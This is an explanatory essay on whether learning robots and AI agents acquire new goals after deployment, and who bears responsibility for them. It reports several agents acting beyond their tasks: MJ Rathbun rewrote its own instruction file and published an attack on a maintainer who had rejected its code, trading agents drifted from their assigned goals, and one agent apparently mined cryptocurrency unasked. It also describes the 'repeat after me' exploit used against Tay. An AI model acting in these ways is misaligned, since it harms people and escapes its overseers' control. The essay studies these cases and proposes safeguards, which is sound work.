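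Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) attributed the chatbot Tay's offensive tweets to a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), they could make Tay post a message by writing "repeat after me" in front of it. If Tay only repeated messages on command, it had learned nothing, because repeating text does not change the program. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and ended by generating offensive messages of its own. These accounts don't make clear how much of the change lasted.

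The attackers knew what they were trying to produce, so they deserve far more blame than a resident who gives honest star ratings. Microsoft was both the developer and the operator of Tay. It had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the program, but it also chose to let a program that learned from strangers speak in public under the company's name. Microsoft accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". It took the blame for missing a type of attack and did not argue that the particular messages were impossible to predict.

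Microsoft added that no developer can fully predict how people will misuse such a system without learning from mistakes. That is probably true in general, but if the vulnerability was a function that publishes whatever a stranger types, it is a weak excuse.

According to Microsoft, its similar chatbot XiaoIce had by then attracted some 40 million users in China without such a scandal. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a New York Times report that people often turned to XiaoIce after a broken heart or a lost job, and often told it they loved it. The two chatbots differed in language, platform and country as well as in their users, so comparing them cannot show how much the users contributed to the different outcomes.

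### An agent that could edit its own instructions

In a case from February 2026, a software agent's instructions may have changed without anyone deciding to change them. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that the project requires a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution. When an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code, he closed the request. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him.

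MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own through online accounts. At the start of each session, an OpenClaw agent reads SOUL.md, a plain-English file that describes its character. Shambaugh points out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that both the owner and the agent can edit this file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent, "This file is yours to evolve." MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions and not stand down when it was right.

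The owner came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh discusses his statement in a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces in full. The owner said he had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. He gave it very little guidance after that, and when it reported other people's comments, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he had neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared, and that his only reaction to the complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally. He left it running for another six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes his apology, which was conditional on the experiment having harmed Shambaugh.

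Nobody has independently confirmed this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Part of his evidence for the first possibility is that the agent did its research and wrote several long posts faster than a person could have, during 59 hours of continuous activity. But the owner is anonymous, has an interest in playing down his role, and could have sent instructions at any point.

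Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who or what wrote the combative lines. Some contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read as if a language model wrote them. A Hacker News commenter quotes the owner as writing that he cannot tell which model introduced or modified "Don't stand down". The owner assumes that the file gradually changed after he connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the owner wrote several lines, the agent added others, and the owner monitored the result only loosely.

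It is also unclear whether the agent acquired a new goal. Attacking the maintainer may have been a new way to pursue its old goal of getting code accepted, just as sitting with the resident could be an odd way of tidying. The attack would be equally harmful in either case. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its article.

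Shambaugh contributed almost nothing except a routine refusal. The companies contributed language models that would write the article, which he believes ChatGPT and Claude would have refused to do on their own websites. But the owner kept switching between suppliers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which also made it harder for any of them to notice a problem.

OpenClaw's developers chose to let an agent rewrite its own character, but their template includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. Another copy of the template includes an instruction to ask when in doubt. MJ Rathbun's file has no such line. The template may not have had one in February, but if it did, the owner or the agent removed it.

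The owner seems to bear the most responsibility if his account is true. He gave the agent a blog and public accounts, told it not to ask him, and kept it running after the harm was clear. Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the public whether an owner directs such an attack or an agent drifts into it. It makes some difference to blame, because the owner chose that character for his agent if he wrote "Don't stand down" himself, but only failed to notice it if he never reread the file. Even then, he had a much better chance of noticing than the resident, who cannot read her robot's weights, because he could have read the whole file in two minutes.

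MJ Rathbun's owner had no history of the file. The template tells the agent to inform its user whenever it changes the file, but this relies on the agent to report its own edits. That instruction was still in the file when the owner published it, and he still could not say where the other lines had come from. OpenClaw could have saved a dated copy after every edit, which would have shown when "Don't stand down" appeared and whether the owner or the agent had added it.

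## Is the new goal the robot's own? Self-generated goals and how to test for them

A dated copy of an agent's instructions can show that the software wrote a line and its owner did not, but not whether the goal in that line belongs to the software in any sense that matters. The tidying robot is a poor test case because it drifted towards a score that its manufacturer had chosen. Roboticists have also built machines with no assigned task that choose for themselves what to practise, and these are the best candidates for robots with goals of their own.

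### A reward for learning

Many of these machines use intrinsic motivation, a reward that the software calculates from its own experience instead of receiving from people. The idea comes from psychology, where it helps explain why animals and children explore when exploring brings them no food. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) note in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* that some researchers consider it crucial to human cognitive development.

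Rewarding a robot for wrong predictions is an obvious way to make it explore, since these show what it has not yet learned, but the method goes wrong outside a simple simulation. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) explains that a robot looking for the least predictable situation might run into a wall again and again because it cannot predict how it will bounce, in which case it would learn nothing and might break.

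Their robot earns its reward for progress instead. Before each action it predicts what its sensors will register, and afterwards it records how far off it was. The reward is the recent fall in that error:

*r*(*t*) = *ē*(*t* − *τ*) − *ē*(*t*)

where *ē*(*t*) is the average squared error over roughly the last 25 attempts in the same kind of situation, and *τ* is typically 15 attempts. If the average falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the reward is 0.15. If it stays at 0.40 because the robot is watching pure noise, the reward is zero. The reward is also zero once the robot has mastered something, because the error has nowhere left to fall.

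Comparing errors only within the same kind of situation prevents the robot from earning a reward just by changing activities. Some earlier designs compared a robot's latest errors with its previous ones, whatever it had been doing. A robot that switched from a hard activity to an easy one was rewarded for the switch, which pushed it to keep switching. Oudeyer and colleagues avoid this with software that sorts the robot's experience into regions and keeps a separate error record for each.

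A tidying robot with this reward would not need stars. It would talk to the resident as long as talking improved its predictions, so the time it spent beside her chair would probably rise and then fall. In the earlier worked example, the robot's time with her only grew. This difference could help an investigator tell the two cases apart, although a person might keep giving a robot things to learn for a very long time.

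### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues tried their reward on a Sony AIBO, the same kind of robot dog as in Matthias's example about galloping. In the Playground Experiment, they put it on a baby's play mat with some toys. It could turn its head to look at them, swing a leg to hit them or crouch to bite them, but it could not walk. Three simple sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. Nobody told it which movement went with which toy. Each action took about a second, and a run lasted nearly a day.

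In the run they describe most fully, the dog went through a series of stages that nobody had scheduled. It began with random movements, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions without aiming at anything, then swung its leg just as aimlessly. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. Only then did it start biting the toy it could bite, and later hitting the toy it could hit.

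To see how regular this was, the researchers recorded several thousand of the dog's actions, trained a model of the mat on them and ran 200 simulated experiments. The dog had a period of reliably biting the right toy in every simulation, and a period of reliably hitting the other toy in 78% of them. Only 34% showed the complete sequence of looking, then unaimed movements, then aimed ones. The researchers could therefore have predicted with some confidence that a particular dog would end up biting the toy, but not what it would be doing at a given time.

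It is less clear that biting the toy was ever the dog's goal. The dog practised biting while its predictions about biting were improving, and it had only one way to bite. Its software had no representation of a goal, and Oudeyer and colleagues think that whether goals can simply emerge from a process like this is one of the hardest open questions in their field.

### Software that proposes its own tasks

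Later systems leave more of the choice of goals to software, usually a language model. *RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses a language model to propose tasks for a robot, set up a simulated scene for each, break the task into steps and write rewards for the steps that need them. The robot then practises in simulation. In Eureka, the reward-writing system described earlier, people choose the task.

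| System | What the software chooses | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Playground dog | What to practise, and for how long | The movements, sensors, toys and learning-progress reward |
| Eureka | The reward for a task | The task, the simulator and the score for comparing rewards |
| RoboGen | The tasks, scenes and rewards | The robot, the stock of objects, the language model and the training methods |

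van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, offer a useful way to compare such systems. They ask whether the constraints that designers fix in advance determine the content of a robot's behaviour or only its form. A washing machine's program fixes the content. The play mat's designers fixed a form, roughly "practise whatever you are improving at fastest", and the toys supplied the content. At the top of their scale, a robot has only the general task of learning as much as it can. They add that this is remote from what buyers of robots need, since companies mostly develop robots for a specific purpose. A household that leases a tidying robot has no obvious use for one that practises whatever it is improving at fastest.

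### When a household robot would form a new goal

Rolf and Crook's *What if* describes two ways in which a service robot might still form a goal that its designers never provided. One is an instruction that requires new behaviour. For example, if an owner asks a cleaning robot to fetch cash from the bank, it needs new goals for crossing roads and queuing. Because the robot could pick up any object its owner asked for at home, it may have no concept of property, in which case nothing in its software would rule out stealing the money.

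The other way is for the robot to take the initiative. It learns a value function, which estimates how much future reward to expect from each situation, and extends the estimate to situations it has never been in. If the estimate for one of these is high enough, the robot adopts that situation as a goal. In Rolf and Crook's example, a robot with no instructions left to carry out predicts that a cake would make its owner happy and grateful, so it bakes one, possibly with an ingredient a visitor is allergic to.

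This is how the tidying robot could have started keeping the resident company, on an afternoon when every room was already clear. In the earlier worked example, the robot could not have started a new activity, because that procedure could only strengthen what it already did. A robot that extrapolates can sit with the resident for the first time before anyone has rated it for doing so, and someone reading the log could tell the two processes apart.

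Rolf and Crook suggest rewarding such robots for social acceptance, so that they pick up unwritten manners along with new tasks. This might stop a robot from serving beef burgers to a vegetarian, another of their examples. But the reward closely resembles the star panel, since the resident accepts the robot most warmly when it sits beside her. Rolf and Crook concede that robots as adaptable as people may have to be as fallible, and they do not argue that anyone should build them.

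They also distinguish three meanings of "goal". A physical goal is the object or situation itself, such as the cake. A teleological goal is one that an observer ascribes to the robot to explain its behaviour. An intentional goal is a representation inside the robot that steers what it does. A relative who says that the robot is trying to be with her aunt has ascribed a teleological goal. Whether the robot also has an intentional goal depends on its software. A planner might store "stay with the resident" as a line of text, while a network trained on star ratings may contain no representation of the goal that an engineer could identify.

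Calling a goal "new" also doesn't show whether it is the robot's own. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas, 2023) defines an open-ended process as one that keeps producing things, including goals, that an observer considers novel. By that definition, a goal can be new to the household even if the manufacturer's engineers would have expected it.

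### Tying the robot's goals to what people want

An open-ended robot can waste time, or it may search somebody's bag or enter a forbidden room because the contents are new to it. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the robot's freedom to learn but directing it with purposes. A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot. Its counterpart inside the robot is a "desire", which is either a need the designer builds in or a mission the robot learns from its user. From its desires, the robot works out concrete goals for the place it is in. "Fruit sorted into containers" might mean apples in a pot in one kitchen and bananas in a basket in another. A desire is aligned with a purpose if both pick out the same situations wherever the robot goes.

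Their illustration closely resembles the running case. A newly bought robot has no mission yet, only a need for energy and a social need. The social need gives it a utility of 1 whenever it is beside a smiling human. During the day it finds people who smile at it, and it stores being with them as a goal. It also visits them at night, when they are asleep. The user approves of the daytime visits and adds a mission that gives the robot another 1 for each. The night visits neither raise nor lower its utility, so the user later adds a penalty of 10 for them and a small reward for recharging at night. A night on which the robot visits people and recharges now scores −9.

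These visits are hypothetical and serve only to explain the framework. The scenario shows that a manufacturer could build in the need for company from the start, in which case only the goal of sitting with this resident would be new. It also shows how much the user has to notice. Suppose the tidying robot received a reward of 1 for each smile and 1 for each cleared room, and a smile took one minute but a room took twenty. The robot would earn the most by staying beside the chair, even though its mission to tidy was a good one. Baldassarre and colleagues list the choice between competing desires as an open problem for their framework.

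Some of the researchers behind the framework have begun to build parts of it. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes a robot that takes a spoken purpose, uses a language model to identify the relevant objects in view, and focuses its exploration on them. In *From Language to Drives* (2026), Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro use language models to question the user about a vague request, split the agreed purpose into weighted missions, and write a drive for each. A drive is a formula for how urgent a mission is. Its value is zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission, and it rises as the situation gets further from that point. They tested the system with 45 deliberately ambiguous requests for three jobs, such as stacking cylinders by size, and report that it produced valid missions and behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot.

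A tidying drive has one advantage over stars: it grows with every bag left in the hallway, so it should eventually outweigh the drive for company, whereas the robot keeps earning stars for conversation however many bags are there. This works only if later learning cannot change the weights. In the system that Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues built, the user talks with the robot mainly at the start, when she decides whether it has understood her, and the tidying robot would have passed that check in its first week.

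### Telling a goal from a habit

Saying that a robot has a new goal means not only that its behaviour has changed but also that we can predict what it will do in circumstances nobody has seen yet. If the robot's goal is to be with the resident, it should turn up wherever she goes, by whatever route is open.

One way to test this is to block the usual route, as with the shut kitchen door in the earlier example. But many household robots can steer round an obstacle, so one detour proves little. Moving her chair to the bedroom for a week is a better test, because the robot then has to change where it spends the afternoon.

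Another useful test is whether the robot will give up stars to stay beside the chair. It gives up nothing if company earns more stars than anything else in the flat, so the household could start giving five stars for tidying and one for company. If the robot went back to work, it would have been pursuing stars all along, with company as a means to them. The test could take weeks. In the worked example, company took up 95.5% of the day by the thirtieth week. With the new ratings, the two activities would take equal time after just under four weeks. If the household only swapped the original scores of three and four stars, this would take about 15 weeks, and someone who gave up after a fortnight would wrongly conclude that the robot preferred her company to any reward.

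Experimental psychologists use a stricter version of this test on rats. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and return the rat to the lever with no food available. If the rat presses less, it was pressing for the food. If it presses as much as before, they call the pressing a habit. Many robots that pass the chair test would fail this one. A policy trained on rewards stores what to do in each situation but may not store the goal that the action serves. A robot with such a policy could follow the resident skilfully from room to room but be unable to stop when company loses its value, until new ratings have retrained it. A robot that plans from an explicit goal could stop without retraining.

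Another approach is to compare predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it the intentional stance to treat a complex system as a rational agent with goals, on the grounds that doing so often predicts well. Suppose the resident spends ten afternoons in the bedroom. An investigator who assumes that the robot's goal is to be with her gives it a 90% chance of joining her on each of them. One who assumes a habit gives it 30%. The robot joins her on eight of the ten. If the afternoons are independent, the evidence favours the goal by

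(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.3⁸ × 0.7²) ≈ 134

to one. Ten ordinary afternoons beside the window would have favoured neither, because both investigators expected the robot to be there. The investigators also have to commit themselves beforehand, since anybody can find a goal that fits once the behaviour is known.

These tests do not all point to the same explanation, and several explanations agree about the chair.

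| Why the robot sits with her | If her chair moves to the bedroom | What should end the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Habit tied to a place | It stays by the window | Retraining in the new layout |
| Unusual way of tidying | It follows if her cups go with her | Somebody else clearing up after her |
| Her request | It follows | Her withdrawing the request |
| Drift towards stars | It follows | Weeks of better ratings for tidying |
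| Self-generated goal | It follows | Removing the goal or the rule that selected it |

### Goals that training could not tell apart

An older experiment shows why moving the chair is a useful test. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a video game in which it ran through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as well as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue an outcome its designers did not intend.

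The reward in that game was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But going right had earned the same score throughout training, so the score favoured neither goal. Better ratings alone would therefore not rule out such a failure in the flat. A manufacturer might train its robot in test homes where the untidiest spot is always next to a person. The robot could learn to go to people instead of untidy spots, and nobody would notice until it met a resident who sits in one room and drops her bags in another.

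That robot would seem to have changed after delivery, although only its surroundings had changed. It would have had its goal when it left the factory, so the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the defect arose later.

### Drift in trading agents

Researchers have measured something like an acquired goal in software agents, again by setting up situations in which two goals require different actions. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), language models manage a simulated investment fund. Their instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invest in. They then receive news items and emails that favour another goal, such as profit, but never include an order to switch. The drift score compares each agent with the same agent without this pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its instructed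 goal without the pressure, and 60% with it, its drift score is 0.2.

All four models drifted. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift significantly in every case. In a harder version, the agents first had to pursue profit as a step towards low emissions and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Agents were generally worse at selling stocks they should no longer hold than at avoiding wrong purchases. The tidying robot also fails by omission, since it does nothing to the bag.

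*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models. All of them showed practically no drift over 30 rounds, except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and showed it that agent's record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift from the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Preliminary tests in a simulated emergency room also suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

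It is debatable whether any of these agents had a new goal. When Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier actions with meaningless text, more of the text led to more drift, which suggests that agents copy patterns from their own record. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, however, and the researchers treat the result as only suggestive. In the longest takeover test by Menon and colleagues, most models correctly identified the goal they should now pursue and put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, which looks more like a habit than a goal. But when Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end of the hardest runs what they were trying to do, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that departed from the assigned one. It also had high drift scores, so a new goal is at least consistent with both its answers and its actions.

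The takeover result also matters for repairs. If the tidying robot's planner is a language model that reads thirty weeks of notes about pleasant afternoons, the robot might be back beside the chair the day after the leasing company installs a better model, because the new model would read the same notes.

### What a real case would have to show

A commercially sold robot that had taken up an activity nobody specified would be better evidence than any simulation. An investigator would have to show that the robot's daily activities had changed over time, that nobody had asked for the new one, and that no software release had introduced it. She would also need to rule out a habit, perhaps by moving a chair to see whether the robot adjusts. The Playground dog does not qualify because, although Sony sold the AIBO to the public, this one ran experimental software in a laboratory. Most humanoids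 cannot qualify yet either, because their policies stay frozen after deployment, according to Nguyen and colleagues. An Alibaba research team has reported that a software agent began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked.

### Whether it matters whose goal it is

A robot that passes every test follows the resident from room to room, gives up stars to stay with her, and behaves as an observer who assumes it has the goal would expect. The goal is then the robot's own in the sense that predicting the robot's behavior requires referring to the goal, and changing the ratings will not be enough to stop the robot from pursuing it.

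These test results are useful, but they do not make the robot a fit target for blame. A chess program also finds another route when its opponent blocks the first, and it will give up a queen to win, yet nobody blames it for a loss. The tests measure how persistently and flexibly a system pursues an outcome, not whether it can judge that leaving a bag in a hallway is wrong, which moral agency would require. A self-generated goal would not be enough for Hakli and Mäkelä either, since they trace the robot's basic motivation back to its engineers. Van Lier and colleagues treat setting final goals as a mark of full, human autonomy and leave it out of their account of robots.

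Whether the goal is the robot's own might still matter indirectly, because it could excuse people from responsibility. Sparrow's argument about weapons depended on machines that act for ends of their own, and an employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee on "a frolic of his own". If a robot itself proposed the goal of keeping someone company, its manufacturer could try the same defence, and could truthfully say that no employee chose the goal and no customer rewarded it.

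The defence confuses the content of the robot's behaviour with its form. The manufacturer did not choose the content, but it chose a form that lets a tidying robot stop tidying when it expects more progress or gratitude from something else. A human servant brings private purposes to the job that an employer cannot remove. The robot has only the purposes that its software lets it form, and the manufacturer could have let it propose new ways of tidying without letting it propose new occupations. The defence is stronger when the manufacturer set such limits and the robot got round them in a way that careful testing would not have revealed. But then the manufacturer's excuse is that it took care and could not have known, and that excuse would apply whether the goal was the robot's own, a habit or a run of stars.

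## Can the change be foreseen, limited and reversed? Technical checks and safety rules

A manufacturer that says it could not have known may mean that nobody could foresee the exact behaviour, such as this robot being beside this chair in the thirtieth week. It may mean that nobody could foresee the kind of change, in which a robot neglects its task to do whatever people rate more highly. Or it may mean that nobody could foresee any change at all, which is hard to believe because the company built the robot to learn.

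### How much somebody has to foresee

Matthias needs the most demanding of these standards, because the kind of change in the running case follows from simple arithmetic about the ratings.

The case for blaming the manufacturer depends on foresight of the kind of change that occurred. Under strict liability, however, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect it did not foresee, unless the development risk defence applies.

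Once the leasing company knows that its robots will change, it has a duty to check on them, even if it has no idea what it will find. It would be fair to hold the resident responsible only if she knew specifically that giving the robot stars for conversation would make it less likely to keep her hallway clear.

A common fund can pay for injuries that nobody foresaw. But whoever sets the premiums needs to know how often robots' goals change after deployment and how often those changes lead to injuries.

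The right precautions also depend on how much a company can foresee. It can test for a foreseeable kind of change before selling the robot and design a limit on it. If the company knows only that something will change, it has to examine each change as it happens and keep a way to undo it.

### Five safeguards for a robot that updates itself

Nguyen and colleagues organise existing methods for controlling changes to a robot's software into five safeguards. Four are update gates, checks that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. The gate that needs the least computation comes first, so that the robot can reject an obviously excessive change without simulating it. The fifth safeguard is human control over the whole process.

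The easiest gate to implement limits the size of each update, so that people can notice a harmful change and reverse it while it is still small. This limit alone might not have stopped the tidying robot. In the earlier worked example with the proxy reward, the share of the day spent on company never rose by as much as five percentage points in a week, so a weekly limit of five points would have let all thirty updates through. Gradual drift also calls for a limit on the total change since the robot's first day, and a total limit of 20 points would have blocked the tenth update.

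The permitted step can also shrink when the robot is less sure of the result. After a technician replaces the gripper, for example, the robot's model of its own body still describes the old one. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore allow only small corrections to the robot's grasp until it has some experience with the new gripper.

An update that is small enough is then tested in a physics simulator or a learned model of the world. The test is only as accurate as the model, and it becomes less reliable as the real robot wears in ways the model doesn't reflect. The simulation also has to contain whatever causes the problem. A test in a simulated flat with bags but no people would pass every update that makes the robot seek company, because the simulated robot would have nobody to sit with.

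The survey *Physical AI* says that after training, engineers validate new weights before releasing them, and the released weights are activated on robots in a separate step. A leasing company could therefore refuse an update that the manufacturer has approved. A robot that retrains itself inside one flat has neither step unless its manufacturer builds them in.

The next gate protects safety-critical skills. An update may improve a robot's overall performance while removing a skill it rarely uses but must perform well. Nguyen and colleagues would reject any update that makes the robot worse on a protected list of safety measures, even if it improves everything else. They call this requirement monotonicity, and they know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces it. Engineers cannot forbid all forgetting, because the robot still has to forget some things, such as where the cups were before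 the household rearranged its cupboards.

Clearing the hallway would belong on the tidying robot's list, but testing whether the robot can still do it would miss a drift in its goals. A penalty for lost competence might miss it too, because the robot could keep the skill but use it less. A better measure would be how long bags actually lie on the floor.

A further gate checks whether the robot's objectives still match what its operator and users intend. This matters most when the robot writes its own rewards, because no person may have read them. In the flat, the leasing company may want the robot to tidy, while the resident, by the thirtieth week, prefers that it keep her company. If the check relied on her star ratings, it would approve the drift using the same proxy that caused it. Somebody has to decide in advance whose intentions govern which parts of the robot's behaviour. The resident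 could reasonably decide how the robot talks to her, for example, but not whether visitors have a clear path to the door.

Human control includes the power to pause learning, return the robot to an earlier state and prevent learning from changing some components. It is the only one of the five safeguards that still works after an update has taken effect. However, rolling back can also erase useful learning. If the leasing company restores the tidying robot's first-week software, the robot also loses what it learned about where the cups go. Nguyen and colleagues report a trend towards storing what a robot learns in small, removable modules instead of altering its main weights. If the preference for company were stored in its own module, a technician could remove it without erasing where the cups go. Neither method would undo the effect on the resident, who may have come to expect company in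 the afternoons.

Software could apply some of these checks automatically. One system in the survey, ShieldAgent, turns written safety policies into rules and checks another agent's behaviour against them. It achieved 90.1% recall, so it missed about one violation in ten. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a version for humanoids that would check proposed updates as well as actions. But it would need a rule to check them against, and existing robot safety standards assume that a machine's behaviour does not change after certification.

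### Counting the failures as well as the average

Because nobody can yet prove that a robot's updates will only improve it, Nguyen and colleagues want manufacturers to keep measuring it for as long as it is in use. They propose four measures. Three of them track how quickly the robot recovers after a change in its circumstances, how much performance it loses in the meantime, and how much of its earlier skill it has forgotten. The fourth is the safety-regression rate, the share of update steps at which the robot is outside its permitted limits:

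*σ*(*T*) = (number of steps outside the limits) / *T*

where *T* is the total number of steps.

Suppose a robot updates itself once a week for a year. Three of the 52 updates (about 5.8%) break a safety limit, and the leasing company reverses each of them before the next update. The robot's average performance may have risen all year, but if the company published only that average, it would omit the three weeks in which the robot was unsafe.

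The rate climbs quickly if nobody reverses the failure. Suppose the tidying robot must spend at least 70% of its time tidying. In the worked example, it falls below that level in week 11 and never recovers, so it is outside its limits in 20 of the 30 weeks, a rate of 67%. But if the manufacturer never set a minimum for tidying, the rate for the same 30 weeks is zero. The rate therefore means little unless the manufacturer also publishes its list of limits. It also doesn't reflect severity, so a bag in the hallway counts the same as a dropped kettle.

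Ordinary benchmarks are even less informative because they score a robot at a single moment. A robot that partly chooses its own tasks can also score well by avoiding those it would fail. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether a humanoid improves from its own experience while both its surroundings and body change, and they consider this the most important gap their survey identified.

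### Should a robot stop learning when it is sold?

A manufacturer could avoid most of these difficulties by freezing the robot's policy at the factory. Its engineers could then test the policy at length, catalogue the ways it fails and state its limits before anyone buys the robot. The list of behaviours in Matthias's operating manual would stay complete, or nearly so. After an accident, investigators could examine the same software the manufacturer tested.

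In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe and reject the case for frozen policies, which they call "not a viably safer alternative" because the world keeps changing after the robot stops learning. Joints wear out, people want new things, the robot meets situations that its training didn't include, and its own actions alter its surroundings. Even a factory arm that repeats one movement gradually loses accuracy. A frozen robot therefore either gets worse or needs people to step in, and they argue that both carry risks.

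Their best evidence comes from software. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, retrains on its users' reactions every hour and a half to two hours. An updated version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn while in use, which added more than $30 million a year in revenue. These are real successes, but acceptance and revenue measure performance, not safety. A bad code suggestion also wastes only a few seconds of a programmer's time, so it is a poor guide to the harm a robot could do on a staircase after a bad update.

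Behdin and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that receive a score designers can trust after deployment, which largely excludes the tidying robot. They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner gets plenty of feedback in an instrumented factory but only sporadic feedback in a home. The tidying robot gets regular scores, but they measure the wrong thing, so learning more from them would only make it drift faster.

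Experiments on safe learning also give reason for caution. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated robots could keep learning without forgetting old tasks or breaking safety rules. In one test, a robot arm learned a series of tasks, such as turning a tap and pressing a button, and lost points whenever it tipped a nearby coffee mug. The table shows four of the seven methods they tried in this test.

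| Method | Jobs completed | Average penalty for tipping the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning (PPO) | 89% | 112,210 |
| Learning under a safety limit (CPO) | 85% | 68,818 |
| Learning under a self-adjusting safety limit (CPPO-PID) | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safety penalty plus protection of old skills (Safe EWC) | 14% | 25,014 |

The penalties varied so much between runs and jobs that they allow only a rough comparison. Still, no method was both careful with the mug and good at the jobs. CPO came closest to being useful, but it tipped the mug more often just after the job changed from the tap to the button, and again when it later returned to the button, although the rule about the mug had stayed the same.

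Coursey and colleagues also tested a simulated running robot that lost and regained its legs. They shielded the parts of the network that had mattered when the robot was behaving safely, but the robot still broke the speed limit almost as much as an ordinary learner, with an average penalty of 6,294 against 7,368. Safe EWC, which penalised the unsafe behaviour directly, reduced the penalty to 393. Engineers who want to protect a safety-critical skill should therefore probably test what the robot does after each update, rather than rely on locking the weights that seem to be responsible.

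All of these robots were simulated, and the researchers told the software whenever the task changed. In a home, nobody does this. For example, the resident did not say in the fifth week that she had begun to enjoy the conversation.

A manufacturer has options between freezing everything and freezing nothing. It could fix only the share of the day spent on tidying, or it could collect experience from many homes, retrain the policy and send out a tested update every month. Behdin and colleagues accept regular retraining as a legitimate form of adaptation, but object that it limits the robot to changes that people think of, when they think of them. They are considering places people know little about, such as other planets. In a flat, waiting a month for a better way to stack plates seems a minor drawback, and monthly updates help in assigning responsibility because a company has decided on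 each change, on a known date.

### What the EU's machinery rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has unusually specific rules for machines that change their own behaviour. The rules cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work.

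The control system of such a machine must not make it perform actions beyond its "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer defines the task, and if it chose a definition as broad as "helping around the home", the rule might not forbid what the tidying robot did. The rule also limits what a machine does, whereas the resident tripped because of something the robot left undone. The Regulation's safety requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and standing beside a chair is not dangerous in itself.

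A more useful rule requires manufacturers to prevent any change to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase, whether the change comes from the machine or its operators. "Operator" is broader here than in the rest of this discussion. It means anyone who operates or adjusts the machine, which probably includes a resident who taps a rating panel. In effect, the rule requires an update gate. If bags left in a hallway count as a hazardous situation that the robot creates, the manufacturer should have blocked the updates that led to it. The manufacturer would reply, as in a liability case, that people create that hazard when they drop their bags.

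To keep the machine safe, people must also be able to correct it at all times. This requirement rules out the most troubling product that liability law might encourage, a robot that learns in the home but that nobody can update, unless people can correct it in some other way, such as with a reset button.

Before sale, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, including hazards that it can foresee as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. It is reasonable to require manufacturers to foresee the kind of change, but the word "intended" is a problem. A manufacturer could argue that this duty covers the tidying robot learning where the cups go but not its drift into being a companion, which nobody intended. The manufacturer would still have to assess the ordinary risks of the robot's use, and that use includes what people do with its rating panel.

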